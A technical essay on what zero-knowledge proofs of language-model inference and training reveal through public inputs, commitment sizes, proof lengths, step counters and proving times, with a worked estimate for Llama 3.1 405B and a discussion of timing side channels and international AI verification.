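The number of public inputs reveals something about the model only if the statement includes large objects in full. For example, if the statement lists the model's score for every possible next token, the count gives the vocabulary size. If it contains only fingerprints, the count is the same for any model. Each layer proof in NanoZK has four public inputs: the fingerprint of the weights, the fingerprints of the layer's input and output, and the layer's position.

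Lookup tables can reveal more than the function they represent. Attention divides its scores by the square root of the head width before applying softmax, and Liang and colleagues build that division into the tables. If each step in a table represents a change of 1 in the raw score, each entry is exp(−1/√w) times the previous one, where w is the head width. An observer who sees a ratio of 0.8825 can calculate that √w is 8 and w is 64. Including the table in the statement would therefore reveal the head width even if the statement didn't list it.

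The number format usually reveals less. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proves inference for models with up to 13 billion weights, storing weights and inputs at a scale of 2¹⁶. Numbers entering softmax have a scale of 2⁶⁴. The proof splits each one into five 16-bit digits and looks up each digit in its own table. Five digits cover 80 bits, which leaves 16 bits for the whole-number part, so an observer learns that the hidden scores stay below 2¹⁶. But every model in the paper, from 125 million weights upwards, uses the same settings, so they don't help an observer tell one model from another. A trainer who tuned the format to each model would lose this protection.

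### The fingerprint of the weights

The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights before making any proof, and in some systems its size reveals the number of weights. Sun and colleagues use a scheme called Hyrax, which needs no trusted setup. The trainer arranges the P weights in a grid with R rows and C columns and publishes one curve point per row:

C_i = M_i1·g₁ + M_i2·g₂ + … + ρ_i·h

Here M_ij is the weight in row i and column j, the g's and h are public points, and ρ_i is a random number that hides row i. To check a claim about the whole grid later, the auditor multiplies the R published points by public factors and adds them up, which gives a commitment to a single combined row of C numbers. The trainer then proves the claim about that row.

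The auditor's work is proportional to R + C, which is smallest when both are about √P. With 2³⁰ (about a billion) weights, the grid then has 32,768 rows, and the commitment takes up 1.6 MB, with one 48-byte point per row. The trainer could put all the weights into one row and publish just 48 bytes, but the auditor's work would rise from about 65,000 curve operations to about a billion.

Other schemes avoid this trade-off. With a universal setup, the trainer can treat the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial f and publish the single point [f(τ)], which takes constant time to check. NanoZK uses a Merkle tree, which hashes the weights in blocks and then hashes the hashes until only one 32-byte value is left. Both fingerprints have the same size for any model.

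The sizes that Sun and colleagues report fit the square-root rule closely. OPT-13B has 104 times as many weights as OPT-125M, and its commitment is about 10 times as large (10.1 MB against 0.996 MB). The size of the commitment divided by √P is between 88 and 92 bytes for all six OPT models, so an outsider can estimate P as (size / 89 bytes)². For LLaMa-2-13B, which comes from a different family and has an 11.0 MB commitment, this gives 15.3 billion weights, about 18 per cent too many. By the same rule, the commitment for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would be about 57 MB.

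A trainer could hide this number with little extra computation, at least in the commitment. Zeros add nothing to a row's sum, so adding a row of zeros requires computing only its random term ρ_i·h, and an outsider can't tell it from any other row.

Proofs of training usually also need commitments to intermediate values, which are far larger than commitments to the weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, each on one example. Its commitments range from 136 MB to 233 MB. For LLaMA-2-7B they total 183 MB, about 23 times the size of the weight commitment in zkLLM. Activations and gradients grow with batch size and sequence length, so the size of the commitments in such a system depends on the training recipe as well as the model.

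### The length of a sumcheck proof

In a sumcheck for a matrix product, the trainer sends one polynomial of degree two per round. Three numbers are enough to describe it, and each takes up 32 bytes, so a product that sums over I terms needs

96 · log₂ I bytes.

A width of 16,384 (2¹⁴) takes 14 rounds, which add up to 1,344 bytes. The two values left over at the end add 64 bytes. Doubling the width adds one round, or 96 bytes.

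A plain transformer layer has six weight matrices. Five take inputs of width d, and the second feed-forward matrix takes inputs of width 4d, so its proof needs two more rounds. If the trainer proves each product separately, a layer needs 6·log₂ d + 2 rounds. For d = 16,384 that is 86 rounds, or 8,256 bytes. Doubling the width adds 576 bytes per layer, about 7 per cent, while each extra layer adds 8,256 bytes.

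Suppose an outsider knows only that the matrix products of some model took 10,836 rounds, about 1.04 MB, and that its width is between 1,024 and 32,768. The model would have about 175 layers at the smallest width and about 118 at the largest, so the outsider knows the depth fairly well. But it would have 2.2 billion weights at the smallest width and 1.5 trillion at the largest, so the total length reveals almost nothing about the number of weights.

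An outsider who knows the protocol's exact byte format can narrow down the width further, because the number of layers must be a whole number. Of the six powers of two in that range, only 16,384 gives a whole number of layers, 126. Proof length is therefore weak evidence about width only if the observer doesn't know the exact format. Even an observer who knows it can't tell a width of 8,193 from one of 16,384, because both are padded to the same size.

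The attention products can change what the proof's length reveals. Each head needs two products of its own, one summing over the head width and one over the tokens. A model with 128 heads of width 128 and sequences of 8,192 tokens would need 7 + 13 rounds per head. If the trainer proved each head separately, the heads would add about 246 kB per layer, 30 times as much as the weight matrices. A model with twice the heads and half the layers would then have a proof of nearly the same length.

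### A test on four models

zkLLMPoT, the checkpoint proof that Liang and colleagues released in October 2026, is a good test of this formula, because it uses sumcheck throughout and they report proof sizes for four models of similar size but different shape. Besides the sumchecks and lookups, the trainer sends commitments to the activations of each layer. The auditor chooses the objective, such as the loss on held-out text, and the range of values to accept.

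The auditor can measure different properties of the same committed weights by changing the objective. The difference in loss between two groups of texts measures fairness. An unusually low loss on a single sequence suggests that the model memorized it. In every case the auditor learns the objective's value, which is part of the statement.

The sizes below are for sequences of 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues benchmarked the main operations on synthetic numbers and added up the results according to each model's published configuration, so the sizes cover only those operations, not a finished proof. The layers, widths and heads also come from the published configurations. For Llama-1.1B, they come from the configuration of TinyLlama, which is almost certainly the model meant.

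| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Sumchecks and lookups | Proof | Proof per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 32 | 1,926 | 17.0 MiB | 0.71 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 22 | 2,048 | 32 | 1,786 | 17.3 MiB | 0.79 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1,536 | 12 | 1,166 | 19.9 MiB | 0.71 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 1,180 | 16.9 MiB | 0.70 MiB |

The formula falls far short of explaining the total proof size. For OPT-1.3B, the weight matrices need 68 rounds per layer, or about 157 kB in all, which is less than 1 per cent of the proof. Lookups and softmax need longer sumchecks. The longest in the system has 23 rounds of five numbers each, and the table in the widest lookup would add 12 more rounds. Even if all 1,926 arguments had 35 such rounds, they would total 10.3 MiB, while the proof is 17.0 MiB. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the fewest arguments but the longest proof.

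The rest is probably commitments to activations and the data needed to open them. For 512 tokens and a width of 2,048, one table of activations has 2²⁰ entries. The square-root scheme commits to it with 1,024 curve points, or about 49 kB. Fifteen such tables per layer would account for 0.7 MiB. This is an estimate based on the commitment scheme, not a figure from the paper, but it would explain why the number of sumchecks has so little effect on proof size.

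The measured proof sizes do reflect the layer count. Three of the four models have nearly the same proof size per layer, even though Qwen is narrower than the others. This is consistent with padding, which raises Qwen's width from 1,536 to 2,048 in the proof. An outsider who had measured OPT-1.3B could divide Qwen's proof size of 19.9 by OPT's 0.71 per layer and get the correct count of 28 layers. The same method gives 24 layers for Llama-1.1B, which has 22. This may be because Llama-1.1B has two features that lengthen a proof, the 32 heads of OPT and the three-matrix feed-forward part of DeepSeek-Coder, while the other three models each have only one. If so, those three agree so closely partly by chance.

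zkLLM is a clear counterexample to the idea that depth is always easy to read. Its proof for OPT-1.3B is 147 kB, about 120 times shorter than the one in zkLLMPoT. OPT-125M has 12 layers and OPT-350M has 24, but their proofs are 141 and 144 kB. For OPT-13B, with 40 layers, the proof is 160 kB. Separate sumchecks for its weight matrices would take at least 205 kB, even if the trainer left out the one number per round that the auditor can work out from the previous round. The trainer must therefore be merging products from different layers, which makes the length grow much more slowly than the depth. Sun and colleagues' own analysis predicts growth in proportion to the number of layers, or to its square root with batching, but the measured growth is slower than either.

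From these proof sizes, an outsider could tell an OPT model from a LLaMa model more easily than a small OPT model from a large one. OPT-6.7B and LLaMa-2-7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, but the OPT proof is 157 kB and the LLaMa proof is 183 kB.

### Constant and linear proofs

Every proof in ZK-DeepSeek is between 32 and 36 kB, whether it covers a single segment of 224 numbers or merges the proofs for the product of a 24 × 7,168 matrix and a 7,168 × 512 matrix. Recursion keeps the size nearly constant, because each merged proof shows only that two smaller proofs passed their checks, and that task is the same size at every level. Wang measured components rather than the whole model, but nothing in the method would make the final proof longer, so its length would not reveal the model's depth, width or number of experts.

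NanoZK comes close to this without merging. Wang describes its proofs as constant in size, at 3.2 to 3.7 kB for each attention or feed-forward circuit, and argues that the size therefore leaks nothing about the architecture beyond what the trainer discloses. But the total for a 12-layer model is about 83 kB, or 6.9 kB per layer, so anyone who knows the size for one layer can divide to find the depth. The size for one layer also rises slightly, from 5.2 kB at width 16 to 5.8 kB at width 256, while the attention circuit grows from 2¹⁴ to 2²² rows. NanoZK's inner-product commitments add two 32-byte points each time the number of rows doubles. Eight doublings add about 0.5 kB, close to the reported increase, so an observer with the exact byte count could work out the number of rows.

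The time it takes to verify a NanoZK proof reveals the size even more plainly. Between those two widths, the number of rows in the attention circuit grows 256-fold and verification time grows 261-fold, from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds. Padding the proof file would not hide this from the auditor, who has to run the verification.

At the other extreme, some proofs grow at least in proportion to the computation. Wang reports that proofs from EZKL, a widely used tool that compiles models into circuits, grow from 26 kB for a feed-forward part of width 64 to more than 14 MB at width 512, so the width is easy to infer from the proof's size. Length can also reflect the data rather than the model. When Liang and colleagues reran the logistic-regression proof by Garg and colleagues, it was 350 MB, although the model has only about a thousand weights. Most of the work in that system is checking the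 data.

Comparing proof lengths across systems therefore reveals almost nothing about the models. Xia and colleagues list proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB from a company called Attestable for Gemma 4 31B. That model has roughly 20 times as many weights as the ones in the zkLLMPoT table, but its proofs are less than half as long as zkLLMPoT's. An outsider can't infer anything from a proof's length without knowing which proof system the trainer used.

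### When the length matters

The proof's length reveals nothing new to an auditor who already has the circuit, as in zkLLMPoT, because the auditor could calculate it from the statement before the trainer sent anything.

The proof's length matters to people who don't have the statement, such as someone who intercepts an encrypted proof. Encryption hides a file's contents but usually not its size. Adding random bytes to the end of the file would be enough to protect against this observer.

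Proof size matters most in a system that is also supposed to hide the circuit from the auditor. Suppose a trainer wants to keep secret whether a model has 24 layers of width 2,048 or 48 layers of width 1,024. With separate sumchecks, the matrix products take about 157 kB in the first case and 286 kB in the second, so the auditor can tell them apart. Padding the proof with random bytes doesn't help, because the auditor has to process every real message and can count them. The simulator for such a system isn't given the architecture either, so the definition of zero knowledge requires both proofs to have the same length and the same sequence of messages. The trainer must therefore either merge everything into a proof of constant size or do enough dummy work to make the smaller case look like the larger one.

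## What do step counts and proving times reveal about a training run?

A run can have a million steps, and an auditor who received a separate proof for each step could count them. A trainer who wants a constant-length proof of the whole run therefore has to merge the step proofs into one.

### Recursion in Kaizen

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system called Kaizen that does this with recursion. In outline, the trainer works through the run in order:

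1. The trainer commits to the data and to the starting weights W₀.
2. After the first step, the trainer makes a proof π₁ that gradient descent on a committed batch turned W₀ into W₁.
3. After the second step, the trainer makes a proof π₂ that gradient descent turned W₁ into W₂ and that π₁ passes the auditor's check.
4. The trainer does the same after every later step, and can then discard the previous proof.

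An auditor who accepts π₃ can rely on all three steps, because the trainer could not have made π₃ without a valid π₂, or π₂ without a valid π₁. The earlier proofs are part of the witness, so the auditor never receives them. Every proof after the first covers one training step and one proof check, so the millionth proof is as long as the second. The trainer also doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance.

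The drawback is that the trainer must write the auditor's check as a circuit and prove it again at every step. Abbaszadeh and colleagues keep the added work small by proving the training step with sumcheck and using a commitment scheme that lets the trainer merge several openings into one. They report that their system, Kaizen, is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and needs at least 224 times less extra memory.

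Their benchmark is VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on batches of 16 images. The published figures differ between versions. The preprint's abstract gives 22 minutes of proving per step, a 1.36 MB proof and 103 milliseconds to check it. Liang and colleagues, who cite the later conference version, list 882 seconds of proving plus 218 seconds of committing (about 18 minutes together), a 1.63 MB proof and 130 milliseconds to check it. In both versions, the proof size and checking time do not grow with the length of the run.

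*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a hidden state from each token to the next. It uses Merkle trees to fold together the commitments and proofs of the steps. For a model with 12 million weights, one step takes 70.1 seconds to prove. The final proof takes 20 milliseconds to check and is 165 kB, a tenth as long as Kaizen's proof for a model of similar size.

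### The step counter

With recursion, the proof's length does not depend on the number of steps, but the statement being proved may still contain that number. A recursive proof usually shows that applying a fixed procedure t times turns the starting state into the current state, and its statement contains t and a fingerprint of each state.

The first step has no earlier proof to check, so the circuit contains a switch that turns the check off. If the trainer could use that switch at any point, they could start the chain in the middle of a run from stolen weights. The circuit needs the counter to prevent this. It allows the switch only when the counter is zero and the state matches the declared starting weights.

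An auditor who knows the batch size can calculate from a public step counter how much data a run processed. If the counter stands at 31,250 and each batch has 16 images, the run processed 500,000 images. An auditor who knows that the dataset has 50,000 images can then work out that the trainer went through it ten times, and one who knows the number of passes can work out the size of the dataset. Developers of large language models go through most of their data about once, so the number of tokens processed is close to the size of the dataset.

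The counter doesn't have to be public, however. Its value passes through the gates without changing the circuit's shape, so the trainer can keep it in the witness. The circuit would add one to a committed counter at each step, and the final proof would show only that the total lies below some cap. This takes a few extra gates and would be enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether a run stayed under 10²⁵ operations. Proof of a minimum number of steps would be less useful to the auditor, because a trainer can add steps that leave the weights unchanged.

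A trainer who hides the step counter can still reveal the count by publishing intermediate results. Kaizen produces a new commitment and proof after every step, so the trainer should release only the last pair. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines step proofs into one certificate per pass over the data, so an auditor who receives all the certificates can count the passes. It also commits to quota counters for each pass, which record how much each data source contributed. The auditor wants to check the quotas, so the claim has to include some fact about these counters, even if only that each is below its limit.

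Merkle trees can also leak the number of steps. If a trainer puts the fingerprints of 31,250 steps into one tree and later opens a single step, the opening contains 15 hashes, one for each level. An auditor can infer that the run had between 16,385 and 32,768 steps, unless the trainer has padded the tree with dummy leaves.

### Claims without a step count

A trainer can also avoid the question by proving something that does not involve the steps. Tan and colleagues proposed this in 2025 for convex models, such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. The trainer proves that the final weights are close to that point. The point does not depend on the random seed, so the trainer would gain little by picking a convenient seed.

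A standard inequality shows why this is checkable even though the trainer may not know the optimum w* exactly. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, then

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖ / μ

where ∇f(w) is the gradient at the finished weights. In the regression example from the start, with records (1, 2) and (3, 1) and answers 4 and 6, the optimum is (1.6, 1.2) and μ is about 0.955. Suppose the trainer finishes at (1.5, 1.3). The errors are (0.1, −0.2), the gradient is (−0.25, 0), and the inequality puts the weights within 0.26 of the optimum. The true distance is 0.14. In practice μ would depend on the private data, but if the loss includes a penalty on large weights, the strength of the penalty gives a lower bound on μ that both sides know.

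The circuit computes one gradient over the whole dataset, which takes about 2NK multiplications for N records with K features. Proving a run with E passes takes about E times as many.

The circuit no longer reveals the number of steps, but one of its dimensions is now the number of records, whereas a step proof like Kaizen's needs only the batch size. The trainer thus reveals the dataset's rounded size in order to hide the length of the run.

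This approach doesn't work for neural networks. Their loss has many points where the gradient is close to zero, including poor ones, so a small gradient does not show that the weights are near the best ones.

Checkpoint claims work for any model because they don't depend on how the weights were produced. The circuit that Liang and colleagues use has no backward pass, optimizer or step counter. The trainer can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the finished one does better on the auditor's texts. This reveals something about the training, but not how long it took.

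The measured losses can still hint at how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues cite earlier results in which adapting a model to biomedical text cut its loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 and raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who measured the same committed weights on several kinds of text could probably tell which kind the trainer had emphasized. Proving only that each loss falls within an agreed range would make this harder, provided the auditor can't keep asking for narrower ranges.

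### How proving time tracks size

In the two-round sumcheck example, the trainer first worked through lists of four numbers and then through lists of two. For lists of 2ⁿ numbers, the work is proportional to

2ⁿ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + … + 2 + 1 = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

so doubling the list doubles the work, although it adds only one round of 96 bytes to the proof. Committing to the weights behaves in the same way, since the trainer does a curve operation for each weight. Someone with a stopwatch can therefore learn much more about a model's size than someone who sees only the length of the proof.

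Liang and colleagues report that committing to a model's weights on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, takes between 124 and 142 seconds per billion weights. An observer who knows the hardware can divide the time in seconds by the midpoint, 133, to estimate the number of weights in billions to within about 7 per cent. If committing takes half an hour, for example, the model has between 12.7 and 14.5 billion weights.

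The time for the proof itself is a poorer guide to the number of weights. It rises only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, while the models grow 104-fold, from 0.125 to 13 billion weights. The time therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights, and a 10 per cent error in the time becomes a 23 per cent error in the estimated size. Differences in architecture cause much larger errors. OPT-1.3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B have about the same number of weights, but this rule would estimate OPT at 2.2 times the size of DeepSeek-Coder.

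The table below compares the two kinds of timing for sequences of 512 tokens. The third column applies the rate of 133 seconds per billion. That rate comes partly from these models, so the close agreement is not an independent test.

| Model | Time to commit | Estimated weights | Heads × layers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 1.32 billion | 32 × 24 = 768 | 58.8 s |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 1.04 billion | 32 × 22 = 704 | 53.2 s |
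| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 1.55 billion | 16 × 28 = 448 | 42.4 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 1.29 billion | 16 × 24 = 384 | 41.0 s |

Proving time follows the total number of attention heads, assuming the trainer pads Qwen's 12 heads to 16. This is because every head compares each token with every other, producing a 512 × 512 grid of scores, and the proof has to cover softmax on every grid, which takes 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time. Four models are too few to establish a formula, and the times, like the proof sizes, are sums of separate benchmarks. Still, an observer with both timings could estimate the number of weights from one and the number of heads from the other.

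An auditor who chooses the test sequences can learn more by varying their length. When the length doubles, the work on the attention grids quadruples, while most of the remaining work at most doubles. Suppose a proof takes 50 seconds for 512 tokens and 170 seconds for 1,024. If a is the time for the part that doubles and b the time for the part that quadruples, then a + b = 50 and 2a + 4b = 170, which gives a = 15 and b = 35. A third length would separate out any work that doesn't depend on length. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor already knows the architecture and gains nothing from this, but the method could expose the architecture in a system that tried to hide it.

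The time needed for a recursive proof of training also depends on the number of steps. At 882 seconds per step, Kaizen would take 319 days to prove the 31,250 steps of the earlier example, so the date on which the proof arrives could reveal the step count even if the trainer hid the counter. If the trainer merges step proofs in pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on, many machines can prove different steps at the same time, and an observer would need to know the number of machines to estimate the step count. The time for a single step can reveal part of the recipe. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a step takes between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove for add-ons of rank 8 and 16 (the rank sets how many weights the add-on has). If the two ends of that range correspond to the two ranks, one timing is enough to tell them apart.

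All of these inferences need a good measurement, which is hard to get. Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users were active on the same GPU. Interference only adds time, so an auditor who can ask for many proofs can use the fastest as the estimate. That works for proving, which is repeated at each audit, but not for the commitment to the weights, which the trainer makes once and reuses. The trainer can also make that commitment long before the auditor appears, so the auditor may not know when the work began, though the company that rents out the GPUs would.

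An observer who doesn't know the hardware can still compare the sizes of two models committed on the same machines, because the hardware's speed cancels out. If committing to a new model takes ten times as long as committing to a developer's published 13-billion-weight model, the new one has about 130 billion weights.

### The Zcash precedent

Timing can also reveal secrets unrelated to size. In *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020) studied Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. They found that the time to generate a proof depended on secret transaction data, in particular the amount, even though all the proofs covered the same kind of transaction and the proof system was zero-knowledge.

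The security reading group topicsec explains in its summary of the paper that the cause was an optimization. The Zcash software computed a long sum of products and skipped every term in which the secret value was zero. The circuit held the amount in binary, so the time depended on the number of ones. For example, 8 is 1000 in binary and adds one term to the sum, while 7 is 111 and adds three. Larger amounts have more binary digits and usually more ones, so their proofs tend to take longer.

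On their Stanford University page about the work, the researchers call the correlation strong but say the leak may be hard to measure and exploit remotely. Their other timing attacks did work remotely. They could tell whether a user was the recipient of a payment by measuring how quickly that user's computer answered certain requests. The developers of Zcash and Monero, another currency, then fixed the flaws.

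Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation* describes the same kind of leak, found later in an audit of Penumbra, another private payment system. A proof for a payment of zero took 334.8 milliseconds, and a proof for a payment of one unit took 341.2 milliseconds. Both used a circuit with 34,630 constraints, so the difference came from the secret values alone. Zellic rated the likelihood of an attack as low, and Penumbra's developers consider the problem outside their threat model.

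Zellic's main worry is software that starts proving as a predictable response to network traffic, because an attacker then knows when to start timing. An audit works this way if the auditor sends a challenge after the trainer has committed, so it is easier to time than a payment that a user makes at a moment of their choosing.

Skipping zeros, the shortcut that caused the Zcash leak, can also reveal information about a model. Software that skips zeros commits faster to a model with many zero weights, so an observer who knows the architecture could estimate how heavily the trainer pruned it. Skipping zeros can also stop a trainer from hiding a model's size by padding the commitment with rows of zeros. A model with 1.3 billion real weights and 1.3 billion zeros would still take about 175 seconds to commit to, while one with 2.6 billion real weights would take about 350.

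### Why the definition leaves out time

The simulator in the definition of zero knowledge only has to imitate the messages, and its running time can differ from the real trainer's. A proof system can therefore satisfy the definition even if its implementation leaks part of the witness through running time.

If the record included the arrival time of each message, the simulator would have to produce believable times from the statement alone, which is possible only if the real times depend on nothing but the statement. When the statement contains the architecture, a proof may take longer for a larger model without revealing anything new, and only delays caused by the secret values are a problem. If the architecture is secret, so is the size of the circuit, and its effect on the time is a leak.

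### Constant-time code

Programmers write constant-time code to keep secret values from affecting how long a program takes. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of what the term has meant, describes the traditional rule that a program must never use a secret to choose which instruction to run next or which memory address to read. Software that skips zero terms breaks this rule, and the fix is to do the multiplication by zero anyway.

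Following the rule in the source code isn't always enough. Brumley describes how a Microsoft compiler from 2015 turned constant-time code for Curve25519, a widely used key-agreement method, into a program whose path depended on the secret. Some processor instructions also take longer for some numbers than for others. Many implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, contained a division that certain compilers translated into such an instruction.

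Reading memory at a secret address can leak information about that address, because processors keep recently used data in a fast cache and another program on the same processor can find out which parts of the cache were used. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, used this to attack hash functions that proof systems rely on. In tests, they recovered on average about 46 per cent of the secret input bits for one version of Reinforced Concrete, a hash function that reads from a lookup table, and typically 2 to 3 per cent for Poseidon, a more common hash function. They did not attack a complete proof system, and the attacker must share a processor with the trainer, as customers of a cloud provider may do.

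Proofs about neural networks use lookup tables for activation functions and softmax, and the trainer has to count how often the model uses each entry. The simplest code would use the secret activation as the address of the counter it increments, and that memory access pattern leaks through a cache. Constant-time code is the remedy, and the slowdown seems tolerable, at least for hashing. Mukherjee and colleagues measured constant-time versions of Poseidon that were 7 to 16 per cent slower than the ordinary ones.

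Even a constant-time prover takes twice as long for twice as many weights, so its running time can leak a model's size. Brumley found this kind of leak in the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and BoringSSL, which load private keys of varying length. BoringSSL has the stricter threat model, but the leak's signal was several orders of magnitude stronger there. If the architecture is secret, the number of weights is a secret length too, and the trainer has to hide it in some other way.

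### Answering on a fixed schedule

The simplest way to hide the proving time is to send every reply after a fixed delay. The members of topicsec discuss a rule for payment networks under which every reply would come 30 seconds after the request. For an audit, the trainer and the auditor would agree on a deadline long enough for the largest model in some range, and the trainer would hold any proof that was ready earlier until the deadline.

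By Liang and colleagues' figures, a deadline of 131 seconds would cover every model up to 13 billion weights. The trainer of the smallest model, with 0.125 billion, would finish after 16 seconds and wait another 115. Waiting uses no computing power, unlike padding the computation itself. The deadline needs some slack, because an auditor could infer from a late answer that the model is near the top of the range or beyond it. On a shared GPU that might slow down 70-fold, the deadline would have to be about two and a half hours, so a trainer who wants prompt audits needs dedicated hardware.

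In an interactive proof, the trainer needs to send every message at an agreed time. Otherwise the auditor can time each round of a sumcheck and see how large the tables are and where each layer ends. Liang and colleagues list one interactive system, Confidential-DPproof, whose auditor stays online for all 100 hours of a proof. Most proofs can avoid the problem by using a standard technique, which hashes the trainer's earlier messages to produce the auditor's random numbers. The trainer then needs to send only one message at an agreed time.

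For a proof of a complete training run, the deadline could be a filing date that a regulator sets for all developers. The proof's arrival date would then not reveal a hidden step count, as long as every trainer has enough machines to finish by the deadline. The owner of those machines could still tell from the GPUs' activity and power use when the work stopped.

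## What could an auditor work out about a frontier run, and how secret is it?

Nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof of a training run on the scale of the largest language models, but anyone can estimate what one would expose for a model whose details are public. Llama 3.1 405B is a suitable example because Meta published figures to check the result against. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the model's dimensions, the number of training tokens, the batch sizes and the total number of operations. Several developers of today's strongest models publish too little to check such an estimate.

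Suppose Meta had proved the run by repeating a circuit for one training step, and the statement contained the circuit and the number of steps.

### Working backwards to 405 billion weights

The circuit contains 126 layers of width 16,384, and the parameter formula for transformers gives 405.8 billion weights for its dimensions. The key and value matrices are only 16,384 × 1,024 each, because the 128 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Overlooking this sharing would overestimate the total by 63 billion, but the matrix shapes in the circuit rule out that mistake.

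If the auditor also knows the total number of operations, 3.8 × 10²⁵, the rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token gives the amount of text:

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 4.058 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.56 × 10¹³

That is 15.6 trillion tokens, the number Meta reports. Because the operation count is rounded to two significant figures, the estimate could be anywhere from 15.4 to 15.8 trillion. The choice of which operations to count matters more than the rounding. An auditor who also counted the comparisons between tokens inside attention would get 14.4 trillion, so both sides need to agree on what counts as an operation.

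An auditor could also work out the token total from the step counts, which would expose part of the training recipe. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens in sequences of 4,096, doubled the batch size and sequence length after 252 million tokens, and doubled the batch size again after 2.87 trillion. Each change alters the shape of the circuit, so the statement would list separate circuits with a step count for each. If a million here means 2²⁰, which fits Meta's description of how it divided batches among GPUs, the run had about 60 steps at the first size, 342,000 at the second and 759,000 at the third. Multiplying each count by its batch size and adding the results gives 15.6 trillion tokens again. The last 800 billion or so tokens, about 48,000 steps, would need further circuits because Meta lengthened the sequences in stages up to 128,000 tokens. The auditor would see when Meta judged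 a larger batch to be safe and how much training it spent on long texts.

Someone who saw only padded dimensions would know much less. The feed-forward width of 53,248 pads to 65,536, and the padded sizes fit any model of this depth with between about 120 billion and 482 billion weights. The estimated training text ranges from 53 trillion tokens for the smallest of these models to 13 trillion for the largest. The total number of operations is the same in every case, so this padding hides how the trainer divided the computation between model size and amount of text, but not the total computation.

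An auditor could also estimate the run's cost from the total. Meta reports about 400 trillion useful operations per second from each of its H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. At that rate, the run took 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to $79 million, within the $60 million to $120 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite for runs of this class.

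### What stays hidden

The auditor would still not learn:

- the 405.8 billion weights themselves;
- the text of the 15.6 trillion tokens;
- the data mixture, which was roughly 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent languages other than English, or how Meta adjusted it during the run;
- the learning rate, which peaked at 8 × 10⁻⁵ after 8,000 steps, and any similar setting that the trainer kept in the witness;
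- how Meta filtered and deduplicated its web data, because the proof starts from the finished dataset.

For this model, the items on the list were probably worth more than the architecture. Meta changed the design little from Llama 2 and credits the improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. The proof would reveal the scale but not the data. A developer with a new attention mechanism would be worse off, because the circuit would contain the mechanism itself and not just its dimensions.

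### What a rival company would gain

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. To decide, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion weights on budgets of up to 10²² operations, then extrapolated to a budget almost four thousand times larger. This gave a recommended size of 402 billion weights, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. A rival who reconstructed the real run would learn the ratio Meta used, about 38 tokens per weight, without paying for the experiments.

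Knowing the exact split between model size and training data seems to be of little use to a rival, because Meta found that at large compute budgets performance barely changes when the split moves a little away from the optimum. Someone who knew only the total number of operations could also have used Meta's published rule to estimate the size of its model to within 1 per cent. Such an estimate would be wrong for a developer who followed a different rule, and badly wrong for a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of its weights unused on any given token.

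The attention layout is more useful commercially. When a model writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. In Llama 3.1 405B, these take up 2 × 126 × 1,024 = 258,048 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at 16 bits per number, so a conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 4.2 GB. If the heads did not share keys and values, it would need 68 GB. The weights take up another 812 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory in one of Meta's eight-GPU servers. From these figures, a rival could estimate how many users a group of servers can handle at once, and therefore roughly the developer's break-even price. The number of weights alone would not be enough for that.

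### What a rival state would gain

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check each other's large-scale AI work without exposing its secrets. They favour methods other than zero-knowledge proofs, such as security features built into chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and whistleblower programmes. In an appendix on related work, they note as drawbacks that such proofs take an enormous amount of computation and don't keep model architectures confidential.

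They support the second drawback with one sentence in a footnote, noting that ZKML, ZkAudit and zkLLM all fail to protect the architecture, which developers "often treat as highly sensitive IP". That description of the three systems is accurate, but the footnote doesn't measure the harm or distinguish a list of layer widths from a new design.

The rest of their paper explains why this matters between states. They argue that it has historically been politically crucial for verification methods to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. Ideally, they want a compliance test to output only yes or no. They warn that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal algorithms, which for them include architectures, optimizers and hyperparameter values. The main dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B are fewer than ten numbers and fit into less than 100 bytes,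 so an ordinary proof of training would leak the kind of information they have in mind, however short the proof is.

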